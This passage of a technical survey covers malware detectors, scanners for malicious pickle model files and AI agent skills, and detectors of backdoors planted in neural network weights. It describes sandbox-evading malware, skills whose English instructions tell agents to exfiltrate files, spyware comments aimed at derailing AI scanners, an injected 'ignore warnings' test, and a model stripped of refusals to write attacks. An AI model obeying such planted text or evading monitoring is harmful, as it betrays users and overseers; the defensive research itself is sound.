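The evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the period that supplied the training files, so their age alone does not explain the result. The result also does not show what any one technique achieves, because a file may have escaped detection because it was packed, deliberately altered or simply new. Classifiers trained on a single format scored 0.85 on evasive .NET programs, a type of Windows software, but 0.47 on 64-bit Windows programs and 0.24 on Android apps. The Android score is based on only 256 malicious files, and the classifier trained on every format scored 0.76 on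 the same files.

Joyce and colleagues infer that their classifier performs well on new versions of known malware families but less well on new families. Dambra's team had found the same weakness in static classifiers of Windows malware.

### Malware that behaves well in a sandbox

A sandbox usually runs a program for a short time with nobody at the keyboard, and malware authors exploit both conditions to hide from analysts what their programs do on a victim's machine. Ngo and colleagues describe malware that does nothing until someone clicks the mouse, answers a dialog box sensibly or scrolls to the second page of a document. Other programs wait for the sandbox to stop. The Cuckoo sandbox stops after two minutes by default, while the Nap trojan of 2013 contained a ten-minute delay.

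Evasive malware stays inactive on machines that look like an analyst's. A system called Scarecrow uses this to defend ordinary users' computers by making them look like analysts' machines.

A quiet run gives a harmful program the label "harmless". If a share *π* of all programs is malicious and a share *e* of those stays quiet, then the wrong labels among the "harmless" ones make up

*πe* / (1 − *π* + *πe*)

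If 10% of a collection is malware and a fifth of that malware stays quiet, 2.2% of the programs labelled harmless are actually malware. If half the collection is malware, 16.7% are. Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Nobody could use labels with this many errors to check whether a detector meets that limit, because correct detections of the quiet malware would count as false positives.

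The gaps Dambra's team found in its sandbox records could come from evasion or from missing servers, so it is hard to tell how many programs hide their behaviour.

Many collections use antivirus verdicts instead of sandbox labels, but these have a similar problem with delay. If Joyce's team had taken the verdicts from the first day, the 6,315 evasive files would have looked harmless. The team labelled a file harmless only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Some malware probably goes undetected for longer, since an earlier study that Pendlebury and colleagues cite found that verdicts settle after about a year.

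Both teams also discarded files when the evidence was unclear. In the Android archive that Pendlebury's team used, about 13% of apps were flagged by some antivirus products, but by too few to count as malware. A detector in use has to judge those apps too, so tests that leave them out are easier than the real task.

### What still works

Features tied to the harmful function are harder for an attacker to change. A program that encrypts a victim's documents has to open and rewrite them, whatever its metadata looks like. Kan and colleagues suggest that their PDF detector stayed accurate partly because many malicious PDFs attack through embedded JavaScript, which the detector may pick up. But features that describe what a program does can still go out of date. MaMaDroid's patterns of function calls decayed fastest, perhaps because they captured relationships that soon became obsolete. Packing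 and obfuscation can also hide function calls from static analysis, although the program must still make them when it runs.

Frequent retraining recovers much of the performance that detectors lose over time. Kan's team compared several ways of updating the two detectors each month over the four test years. In the partial updates, analysts labelled only the apps that the detector classified with the least confidence.

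| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in total | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps gave the largest improvement per label. That is about 42 apps a month, and an earlier estimate cited by Kan and colleagues is that an average company can label 80 a day. Labelling every app would mean about 138 a day. Even complete monthly retraining left both detectors slightly below their scores on random splits. An alternative to updating the detector is to raise the share of malware in its original training set, which requires no new labels. This increased Drebin's AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51. It cut missed malware by about a fifth but nearly quadrupled false alarms.

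A detector can also set aside files it classifies with low confidence for closer examination. When Kan's team let the detectors do this, Drebin set aside 29,391 of the 201,490 test apps, about 15%, and its AUT rose to 0.54. DeepDrebin set aside 17% and reached 0.61. In the earlier study, however, MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 with this option, so a detector's confidence does not always predict its errors well.

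The closer examination could be a sandbox run. Ngo's team measured about 0.2 seconds for a static verdict and 70 seconds for one with a run. At those speeds, sending 15% of files to the sandbox would take an average of about 10.7 seconds per file, and sending 1% would take about 0.9 seconds. This approach depends on the detector having low confidence in its verdicts on the files that need a sandbox run. An attacker who knows the detector can keep altering a file until it is classified as harmless with high confidence, so it never reaches the sandbox. Sending a random sample of confidently cleared files to the sandbox would catch a few of these, provided that they misbehave during the run.

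## Scanning model files and agent add-ons for hidden code

Some model files contain code that runs when they are loaded, so sites that share models scan uploads for harmful code. Add-ons for AI agents pose a similar problem, but they are partly instructions in ordinary English, which a code scanner cannot check for harm.

### How loading a model can run code

To share a trained model, its developer has to save it to a file. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in tool for this called *pickle*. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python executes one by one to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. A software library might use this to call a function that reads the model's weights from disk. An attacker can instead name a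 function that executes operating-system commands, and Python will call it while loading the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen login details and opened remote connections to attackers.

Harmful code in a pickle file runs on the user's computer during loading, before anyone gives the model an input. Harmful behaviour stored in the weights, such as a backdoor, acts through the model's outputs. A file can contain either without the other, so a scan that finds no harmful code does not show that the weights are safe.

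### Checking a file's imports

Most scanners disassemble a pickle file, collect the names of the functions it imports and compare them with a list. ModelScan mainly uses a *denylist* of dangerous functions, so it misses attacks that use unlisted functions. Fickling uses an *allowlist* of safe functions and flags everything else, so it raises false alarms about harmless functions that aren't on its list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, combines the two.

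Both kinds of list classify a function by its name, which often isn't enough. The Python function `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. Many harmless image-recognition models from the YOLO family use it when they are loaded, but an attacker can also use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. A scanner has to flag both uses or neither unless it examines what the function does in each file.

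*Decompilation* translates the pickle instructions into an equivalent Python program, which shows the arguments as well as the names. Fickling can do this, and so can MalHug, a research system for finding malicious models. A scanner can then apply *data-flow analysis*, which traces where each value comes from and where it goes. For example, it can show whether text in the file ends up as a command to the operating system.

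*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compared four static tools: Python's own disassembler, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Nice took harmless model files in three formats, added code to some, and ran the tools on the whole collection. Static scanning could detect the added code, but some tools flagged many harmless models and others missed altered files in particular formats. Nice concluded that a company should not rely on any one of these tools to decide which models to admit.

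### How often the scanners are wrong

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same problems on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO.

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Files not scanned | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.21 |
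| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner failed to scan. ModelScan missed 7 of the 83 malicious files it scanned and failed to scan another 9. A site that admitted unscanned files would let through 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%. Many of these failures occur because AI libraries can pack pickle instructions inside other kinds of file, and a scanner may not look for them where the library does.

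Fickling's false alarms come from its short default allowlist, which omits most functions from AI libraries. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) said that users could extend the list and that false alarms would fall as it grew. But with its default settings, Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model in Qin's test.

These rates also depend on how the tester reads a scanner's output. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6.3% of 252 harmless models. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) used the same collection and reported that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, perhaps because the study counted any issue in the scanner's report as a detection.

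Ohayon and colleagues also trained a classifier that uses no list of functions. Its features are the share of a file's instructions that belong to each type:

*fᵢ* = *nᵢ* / Σⱼ *nⱼ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of instructions of type *i*. For labels, the researchers decompiled 727 files from Hugging Face and read the resulting code, and they judged 79 of the files malicious. On held-out files from this collection, their random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. On the collection Kellas's team had assembled, it caught 93% but wrongly flagged 39%. The mix of instructions partly reflects which library saved the model, so harmless files from an unfamiliar library may look suspicious. The classifier takes less than a millisecond per file, but it would need new training data before a site could use it on a different mix of models.

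#### Following what a function does

DITTO tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each suspicious function. It works in four steps:

1. Start the AI library's normal loading process, so that the library itself finds the pickle instructions, but intercept them before they execute.
2. Imitate the routine instructions. For imports and calls outside an allowlist, record what would happen without doing it.
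3. Keep only the steps connected to those suspicious operations.
4. Give these steps to a language model and ask whether they look like normal loading or an attack.

The third step shortens the average record from about 255,000 tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to 28,000. Without this step, false alarms rose from 7 to 50. Accuracy also depends on the language model. Replacing the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano reduced false alarms to 3 but caused the scanner to miss 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the scanner made no errors.

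DITTO's results may be optimistic, because 715 of the 1,051 test models came from the same team's study of where older scanners fail, and that study also guided DITTO's design. But some evidence from practice supports the high false-alarm rate reported for PickleScan. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular recent repositories. The site had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found all of them harmless.

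### Learning how harmless models behave when they load

Another approach is to load the model in a sandbox and watch what it does. ModelTracer, an earlier tool of this kind, looks for particular requests to the operating system, such as starting another program. This amounts to a denylist of behaviour, and it missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas's test. Many of the models it missed read or wrote files instead.

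Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, tried to avoid such lists. Their system, DynaHug, learns what normal loading looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it. They assumed that models for the same task load in similar ways, so they trained a separate detector for each of three tasks: generating text, classifying text, and turning text into numerical features for other programs.

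For each task, DynaHug uses about 2,000 of the most-liked models on Hugging Face, excluding any the site had flagged. It loads each one in a sandbox and records its *system calls*, or requests to the operating system, with the Linux tool strace. The features are which types of call occurred and how many times. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around these harmless examples and flags any model outside it.

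Few real malicious models exist, so the researchers made more by inserting harmful code into harmless ones. Half of the text-generation models they made contained code from known malicious models, and the other half contained code that works through little-known Python packages. The table shows how many models each tool flagged.

| Tool | Method | Real malicious (25) | Known code inserted (1,000) | Little-known packages (1,000) | Harmless (2,025) |
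|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static | 23 | 1,000 | 44 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static | 23 | 1,000 | 44 | 0 |
| Fickling | Static | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,025 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 25 | 828 | 907 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 25 | 1,000 | 986 | 1 |

PickleScan and ModelScan did as well as DynaHug on known attacks but missed 956 of the 1,000 that used little-known packages. An attacker can choose from many such packages, but any code that starts a program or opens a network connection must still do so through system calls to the operating system. System calls are therefore a more stable sign of this kind of attack than function names.

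The design of the test weakens the comparison. The 2,000 artificial models contain only 84 distinct pieces of harmful code, 64 from known attacks and 20 that use little-known packages. The researchers trained DynaHug only on harmless models, but they chose its settings using models with known attack code. PickleScan flagged no harmless models partly because the researchers had already excluded those flagged by Hugging Face, which uses a version of PickleScan. On models that produce numerical features, DynaHug caught 13 of 17 real malicious models and wrongly flagged 18 of 2,017 harmless ones.

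Nambiar and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on pickle instructions instead of system calls, and it flagged every model. Combining the two kinds of features gave exactly the same results as system calls alone. Nambiar's team attributes the static detector's failure to its lack of information about execution. But Ohayon's team also trained a one-class support vector machine on the frequencies of pickle instructions, and it caught 87.5% of malicious files while wrongly flagging about 14% of harmless ones. The complete failure of Nambiar's static detector therefore seems due to its particular setup.

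DynaHug has to load every model it judges. Its developers used a cloud machine with four virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and skipped models that might have exceeded that memory. Training on 3,000 models per task gave slightly better results than training on 2,000, but they used 2,000 because collecting the records took so much computation. The static scanners in Qin's test took about a fifth of a second per file on a laptop, with no risk of setting off an attack.

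DynaHug also depends on the harmful code running in the sandbox, and its developers assume that attackers do not try to detect or disrupt the monitoring. They did test four stealthier attacks, including one that delays its harmful action and one that checks for an analyst's machine, and DynaHug detected all four. It detected the one that checks for an analyst's machine because the check required extra system calls. This small test doesn't show how well DynaHug would detect an attack that adjusted the number of calls to look normal.

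### Removing the code

A site can avoid most of these difficulties by accepting only file formats that hold no instructions to execute. Hugging Face released one such format in 2022, SafeTensors, which stores weights as numbers in a fixed layout. GGUF, a format from 2023, also restricts a file to predefined kinds of data. However, a SafeTensors file doesn't include the code that defines the model's structure, so the user has to get that code separately and trust its source. Converting a model to SafeTensors also doesn't remove any backdoor in its weights.

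Many developers still use pickle. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, often alongside a SafeTensors copy. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that newer projects use pickle less, but the second study covered only new repositories, so the older files may still be there.

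For these files, a *restricted loader* allows only approved functions to run. PyTorch, the most common AI library, now uses one by default. In Kellas's test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused to load 95 of the 252 harmless ones. When a loader rejects a model people want to use, they may turn the protection off, and some libraries do this for them.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate allowlist for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then enforces the list when a model is loaded. PickleBall also blocked every malicious model, and it loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added about 2% to loading time. An attacker might still combine permitted functions to do harm, although the researchers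 knew of no such attack.

### Add-ons for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files or running programs. Users extend agents with plug-ins, with tool servers that offer extra functions, and with *skills*. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when it needs to do a particular job. These instructions cannot be removed for safety, as code can be from a model file, because they are what users install the skill for.

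A malicious skill can contain harmful code in its scripts, or it can contain English instructions for the agent to do something harmful, such as sending a user's private files to an outside address. An ordinary code scanner would not flag such an instruction.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Most of the malicious skills combined several techniques, and they had an average of four vulnerabilities each. Processing the whole collection took about 72 hours on a 64-core server, or 2.6 seconds per skill. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), researchers confirmed the 157 by "detonation", or running them and observing the harm.

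Scanners flag far more skills than this. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners on Skills.sh, a public directory, flagged between 3.79% and 13.76% of skills, while a classifier built on GPT-5.3 labelled 38.8% as malicious. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, only 33 were flagged by all five. If the true share of malicious skills on Skills.sh is also 0.16%, only about 4% of the alarms from the scanner with the lowest rate would be correct, even if it caught every malicious skill. The true share could be higher, because the 157 confirmed cases may not include every malicious skill in the collection they came from.

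Scanners may also disagree because they measure different things. *Beyond Maliciousness* separates a skill's intent from the authority it gives an agent. A skill for managing cloud servers may need passwords and the power to delete data, so it is risky even though nobody designed it to do harm. A scanner that flags excessive authority will flag this skill, while one that looks only for malicious intent should not.

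Measuring error rates requires skills with reliable labels, and several groups built such collections in 2026:

| Collection | Contents | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench* (2026) | Attacks through code and through instructions | Running the skills |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | 7,505 malicious, 2,235 harmless | Several existing sources |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) | 117 malicious, 117 harmless | Manual checks |

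*MalSkillBench* used a language model to write malicious skills, after removing the model's tendency to refuse such requests. A different model helped check the results, so the first model did not evaluate its own output. Running the skills matters because a language model can easily write an attack that doesn't work.

*MaliciousSkillBench* includes one test that keeps related malicious skills together when splitting the data and another that holds out entire sources. This avoids the problem that made random splits misleading for malware. However, about 77% of the collection is malicious, so a much larger share of alarms would be correct in this benchmark than in a real directory.

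The manually checked collection has a different weakness. It is too small to test whether a scanner meets the 0.1% false-positive limit that Joyce and colleagues consider necessary for many malware-detection tasks. It contains 117 harmless skills, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.9%.

The choice of scanners also affects what a comparison can show. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines static, dynamic and agent-based analysis, and compares only scanners whose code and detection rules are public. It excludes tools designed mainly to find *prompt injection*, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions.

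### Text aimed at AI-based scanners

Language models are attractive as scanners because they can read both the code and the English in an add-on, but this also lets an attacker write text aimed at the scanner. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a spyware developer put a long comment at the start of a JavaScript file. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI system and text about nuclear and biological weapons. JavaScript ignores comments, so the spyware still worked. The comment seems intended to make a language model refuse to continue or lose track of its task before it reaches the harmful code.

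This trick works only on systems that give the file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted. It has no effect on rules that search for known patterns or tools that analyse the program's structure. A scanner could also treat a refusal as a reason for closer inspection instead of letting the file through.

Qin and colleagues ran a small test for the same weakness in DITTO. They hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps and added text telling the language model to ignore warnings. DITTO still identified the attack, but the researchers accept that a more carefully designed message might succeed. DITTO therefore outputs the suspicious steps with its verdict so a person can check them.

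Removing comments before analysis would protect a scanner that reads JavaScript, because comments do not affect what the program does. This defence would not work for skills, because the agent acts on a skill's text. The scanner has to read the same text, including any part an attacker wrote to mislead the scanner.

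## Reading planted backdoors from the weights of image classifiers

A model file can pass every code scan and still have a backdoor in its weights. To find such backdoors, researchers train many small neural networks, plant backdoors in about half of them, and train a second model, a *meta-classifier*, to tell the two groups apart. Much of the early work used image classifiers, which are small enough to train by the thousand. Detectors that read the weights can be almost perfect on backdoors like those in their training examples, but their results on other kinds range from excellent to no better than guessing.

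### Building a bank of networks

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the builder typically adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some of the training images and relabels them as a chosen target class. The network learns its ordinary task and also learns to output the target class whenever an image contains the trigger. The builder labels the network "backdoored" because it was trained this way, then checks the label by running the network on images with the trigger and measuring the *attack success rate*, the share it assigns to the target class.

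Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained 400 networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate for their convolutional networks was 100%. These networks classified 93% of ordinary images correctly with or without a backdoor, so accuracy on those images could not be used to tell which networks had one.

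A clean network that is badly trained and keeps confusing two classes behaves much like a backdoored one. Reese and colleagues report that such errors caused many false alarms in the US TrojAI programme. The programme's test team therefore trained its networks to be accurate and to resist *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no planted backdoor.

Building these examples takes a lot of computation. One TrojAI image classifier took five to ten hours to train on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, so a set of 1,000 would take 5,000 to 10,000 processor-hours.

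### A network that reads other networks

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) used a neural network as the meta-classifier and gave it the weights of other networks as input. They trained it on about 4,000 clean and backdoored convolutional networks that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The meta-classifier was correct on more than 99% of new networks when their triggers came from the same distribution as those in training. For backdoors from outside that distribution, the abstract reports only "some success".

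The 99% result means that planting these backdoors left a consistent trace in the weights. Part of that trace may be specific to these triggers or to how the researchers trained the networks, which would explain the weaker results on other backdoors. All the networks also performed the same task, while a site that accepts uploaded models receives them for many tasks.

Earlier studies had found such traces. *MLDS* (2021) presents a dataset for analysing networks by their weights. Simple classifiers trained on 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks could detect the differences between them, though these networks imitated simple automata instead of classifying images. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* notes that most work on reading weights tried to recover easier properties, such as training settings or accuracy, and describes Langosco's detector as a notable exception.

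#### Turning weights into features

The simplest input for a meta-classifier is a list of all the network's weights. Huster and colleagues started from such a list and used a linear classifier, in these steps:

1. If the networks were fine-tuned from a common model, subtract that model's weights, leaving only the changes.
2. Divide the numbers in each *tensor* (a block of weights belonging to one part of the network) by their standard deviation.
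3. Fit a separate classifier to each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that work best on held-out networks.
4. Within those tensors, rank each weight by how far its AUC is from 0.5, and keep the top 1,000. An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, because it means that low values accompany backdoors.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the weights that remain.

Learning from examples is useful here because a backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to guess. Huster's team found that the average size of the weights separated clean from backdoored networks in one TrojAI round no better than chance, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that received the size of each tensor separately reached 64% accuracy, so the sizes contained some information, but not as a simple increase in the average.

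### One network, many weight lists

Reading raw weights has a difficulty called *permutation symmetry*: the same network can have many different lists of weights. Consider a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, or neurons:

*y* = 3 · max(0, 2*x*) + 5 · max(0, −*x*)

The weights into the two units are 2 and −1, and the weights out of them are 3 and 5, so the list is (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the units changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3) but leaves the function the same. Both versions output 6 when *x* = 1 and 10 when *x* = −2. A detector that used the first number in the list as its score would give 2 for one version and −1 for the other.

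A layer of 64 hidden units can be ordered in 64! (about 10^89) ways, and each further layer multiplies the total. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce any order, so the same position in two networks' lists of weights can refer to unrelated parts. An attacker can also reorder the units without changing what the network does.

Huster's team dealt with this by sorting the numbers in each tensor. Both versions of the small network then have the incoming weights (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights (3, 5). But sorting loses which weights belong together. A different network, 5 · max(0, 2*x*) + 3 · max(0, −*x*), gives the same sorted lists but outputs 10 when *x* = 1.

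The table shows the AUC of Huster's detector with and without sorting. The networks with random starting weights come from a 2022 competition, and the pretrained ones come from TrojAI.

| Images and network type | Starting weights | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
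| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made a large difference for three of the four groups that started from random weights. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model probably keep much of its order, so sorting them discards useful information. The loss from sorting may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the same sorted detector scored 0.99 on TrojAI's own hidden test for that round.

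#### Building the symmetry into the detector

Another solution is to use a meta-classifier whose output cannot depend on the order of the units. SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, worked out what such a function looks like. A general function of three inputs, up to squared terms, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the inputs, and nine for products of two inputs. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, the three input coefficients have to be equal. The nine product coefficients can take only two values, one for an input multiplied by itself and one for a product of different inputs. This leaves

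*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*xᵢ* + *c* Σ*xᵢ*² + *d* (Σ*xᵢ*)²

with four coefficients, however many inputs there are. Weight matrices need a more complicated version, because their rows and columns can both change order, but the principle is the same.

SRI built neural networks from operations of this kind and tested them on TrojAI models that classify PDF files as harmful or harmless. A version that took the raw weights as input had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one given only histograms of the weights and related statistics. Using the raw weights was feasible because the models were tiny. A model with ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would have needed more than the 24 GB of memory on the team's graphics processor.

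### Detectors that need fewer backdoored examples

Some methods look for a known sign of a backdoor or for any departure from normal weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a sign in the final layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger works on every image, the classifier must assign a much wider range of features to the attacker's chosen class than to the others, and the weights in that class's row tend to have an unusually large sum. The team tested for an outlying sum with Dixon's Q, which is the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour, divided by the range of all the values. If the row sums are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3, then Q is 2.0/2.3, or 0.87, which suggests that the last class is an outlier.

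This method requires the inputs to the final layer to be zero or positive, as they are in most common designs, and assumes that the trigger affects images of every class. Reese and colleagues note that row sums vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so a collection of clean and backdoored networks still helps to set the threshold.

*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) describes a method that needs only clean examples. The defender trains several networks on a clean dataset, fits a statistical model to the weights in selected layers, and flags any network whose weights look unlikely under that model. This could suit a company that pays someone else to train a network on its own data, but not a public site that hosts uploaded networks, because the operator would need the clean training data for each upload.

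Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, returned to using labelled examples but first compressed the weights with independent vector analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. They report that their method was faster and more accurate than competing methods on image classification and object detection.

### Learning which inputs to try

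Two methods from 2019 also train a meta-classifier on a bank of networks but give it the networks' outputs instead of their weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD. It works as follows:

1. Train many clean and backdoored networks on the same task as the suspect network. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, gives 2,048 of each as an example.
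2. Vary the attacks widely, with triggers of random shape, size and transparency.
3. Feed a small set of inputs, such as ten, to every network and join the outputs into one list per network.
4. Train the meta-classifier on these lists while also adjusting the inputs, so that the outputs become more informative.
5. Feed the finished inputs to the suspect network and classify its outputs.

According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the detector's threshold is the median score of all the networks in the training bank. Half of these networks have backdoors, so the median falls between the scores of the clean and backdoored networks if the meta-classifier separates them well.

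Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, optimised a few images so that a network's outputs on them reveal whether it has a backdoor. They tested the method on thousands of networks trained on four image datasets, including ones of traffic signs and handwritten digits.

Reordering hidden units does not change a network's outputs, so permutation symmetry does not affect these methods. They can also handle new network designs better. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that Kolouri's method worked on networks whose depths and numbers of neurons differed from those in training, while MNTD requires outputs of a fixed size. It also reports that both methods generalised well to new triggers. The 2020 review, however, warned that success might depend on the variety of triggers in training, and that a meta-classifier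 built for CIFAR-10 networks could not judge networks trained on handwritten digits.

Both methods are dynamic because they run the suspect network, even though a few runs take little time. The inputs do not have to contain the trigger, because the meta-classifier looks for side effects of the backdoor in the network's other outputs. An attacker who could remove those side effects would defeat these methods, but might not change what a weight-based detector finds.

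### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI provided a harder test because the researchers who built the detectors did not build the test models. The programme started in 2020 and ran in rounds. In most rounds, teams received labelled training models and submitted their detectors as software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran on hidden models. The programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware classifiers and agents that play simple games.

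The table compares the AUC of Huster's detector with that of a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). The ICSI detector is a classifier trained on statistics of each layer's weights, such as their mean, spread and singular values. The last column gives the best result by any team other than Huster's.

| Round and type of model | Huster, raw weights | ICSI, weight statistics | Best other team |
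|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | not given | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | not given | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Static detectors did very well in most of these rounds, and Huster's was the best on image classifiers. It used the same method every time, while competing teams adapted theirs to each round. But its scores were not always usable as probabilities. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and is 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 50%. In round 16, Huster's detector ranked the models fairly well, but its cross-entropy was exactly 0.69. In round 13, its cross-entropy was 1.14, much worse than if it had always output 50%.

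#### New triggers

The training and test models in round 13 had different distributions and triggers. The best result, 0.93, came from a Purdue University team that used trigger inversion, the dynamic method that searches for the trigger. Huster and colleagues conclude that their detector is sensitive to major changes in the models it judges. The small training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because round 13 had 121 training models across three architectures, and the detector scored 0.97 in round 15 with 120 across three.

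The sorted detector can sometimes catch backdoors whose trigger it was not trained on. Huster's team split its Fashion MNIST networks into a group with a checkerboard trigger and a group with a faint watermark, then trained the sorted detector on one group and tested it on the other. When trained on watermarks and tested on checkerboards, it scored 0.97 on convolutional networks and 0.83 on simpler, fully connected ones. When trained on checkerboards and tested on watermarks, it scored 0.99 and 1.00. Without sorting, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. The images and architecture stayed the same in these tests. Round 13 changed more things at once, so it is unclear from its result which change caused the failure.

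NIST later analysed 96 of the better detectors from round 11, some static and some dynamic. Their accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models whose triggers were not Instagram-style filters. These filters change the whole image, and NIST found smaller, localised triggers harder to detect.

#### New architectures

Huster's detector cannot be applied directly to a new architecture, because the list of weights has a different length and its positions have different meanings, so the team had to train a separate classifier for each architecture. SRI tried to avoid this by ignoring the order of the layers as well as the order of the units, but a detector of this kind scored only 0.68 in round 11. Reese and colleagues suggest that it may have been too strong to assume that the order of the layers doesn't matter.

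Detection accuracy varied even among familiar architectures. In round 11, ICSI's detectors correctly classified 88% of ResNet-50 models, 83% of vision transformers and 77% of MobileNets.

NIST also tested detectors from three earlier image rounds on models from the other rounds in that group. One team's entries for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors generalised more broadly with each round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model. NIST tried to run older detectors on the 2022 models too, but a software update had left the detectors unable to load the files.

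Static detectors generally did worse on larger models. ICSI found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. One explanation is that a large network with an easy task has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. But a larger model also gives the detector more features to learn from, so the detector needs more training examples. These experiments did not separate the two effects.

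### Work from 2025 and 2026

The TrojAI final report, published in 2026, describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. It also suggests using a fast check of the weights to select models for trigger inversion. Inversion could then recover the trigger itself, which is stronger evidence than a suspicious score. However, as with sending only doubtful files to a sandbox, inversion would not help with a backdoored model that passed the first check.

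Newer weight-reading methods, such as the adapter detector from Puertolas Merenciano's team, often target fine-tuned language models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for reading weights because methods that record a model's internal activity can detect only behaviour that occurs on the chosen inputs. In July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, often without their training data. Versions of one base model may also be easier to compare than networks trained from random weights, since Huster's results suggest that fine-tuning largely preserves the order of the hidden units.

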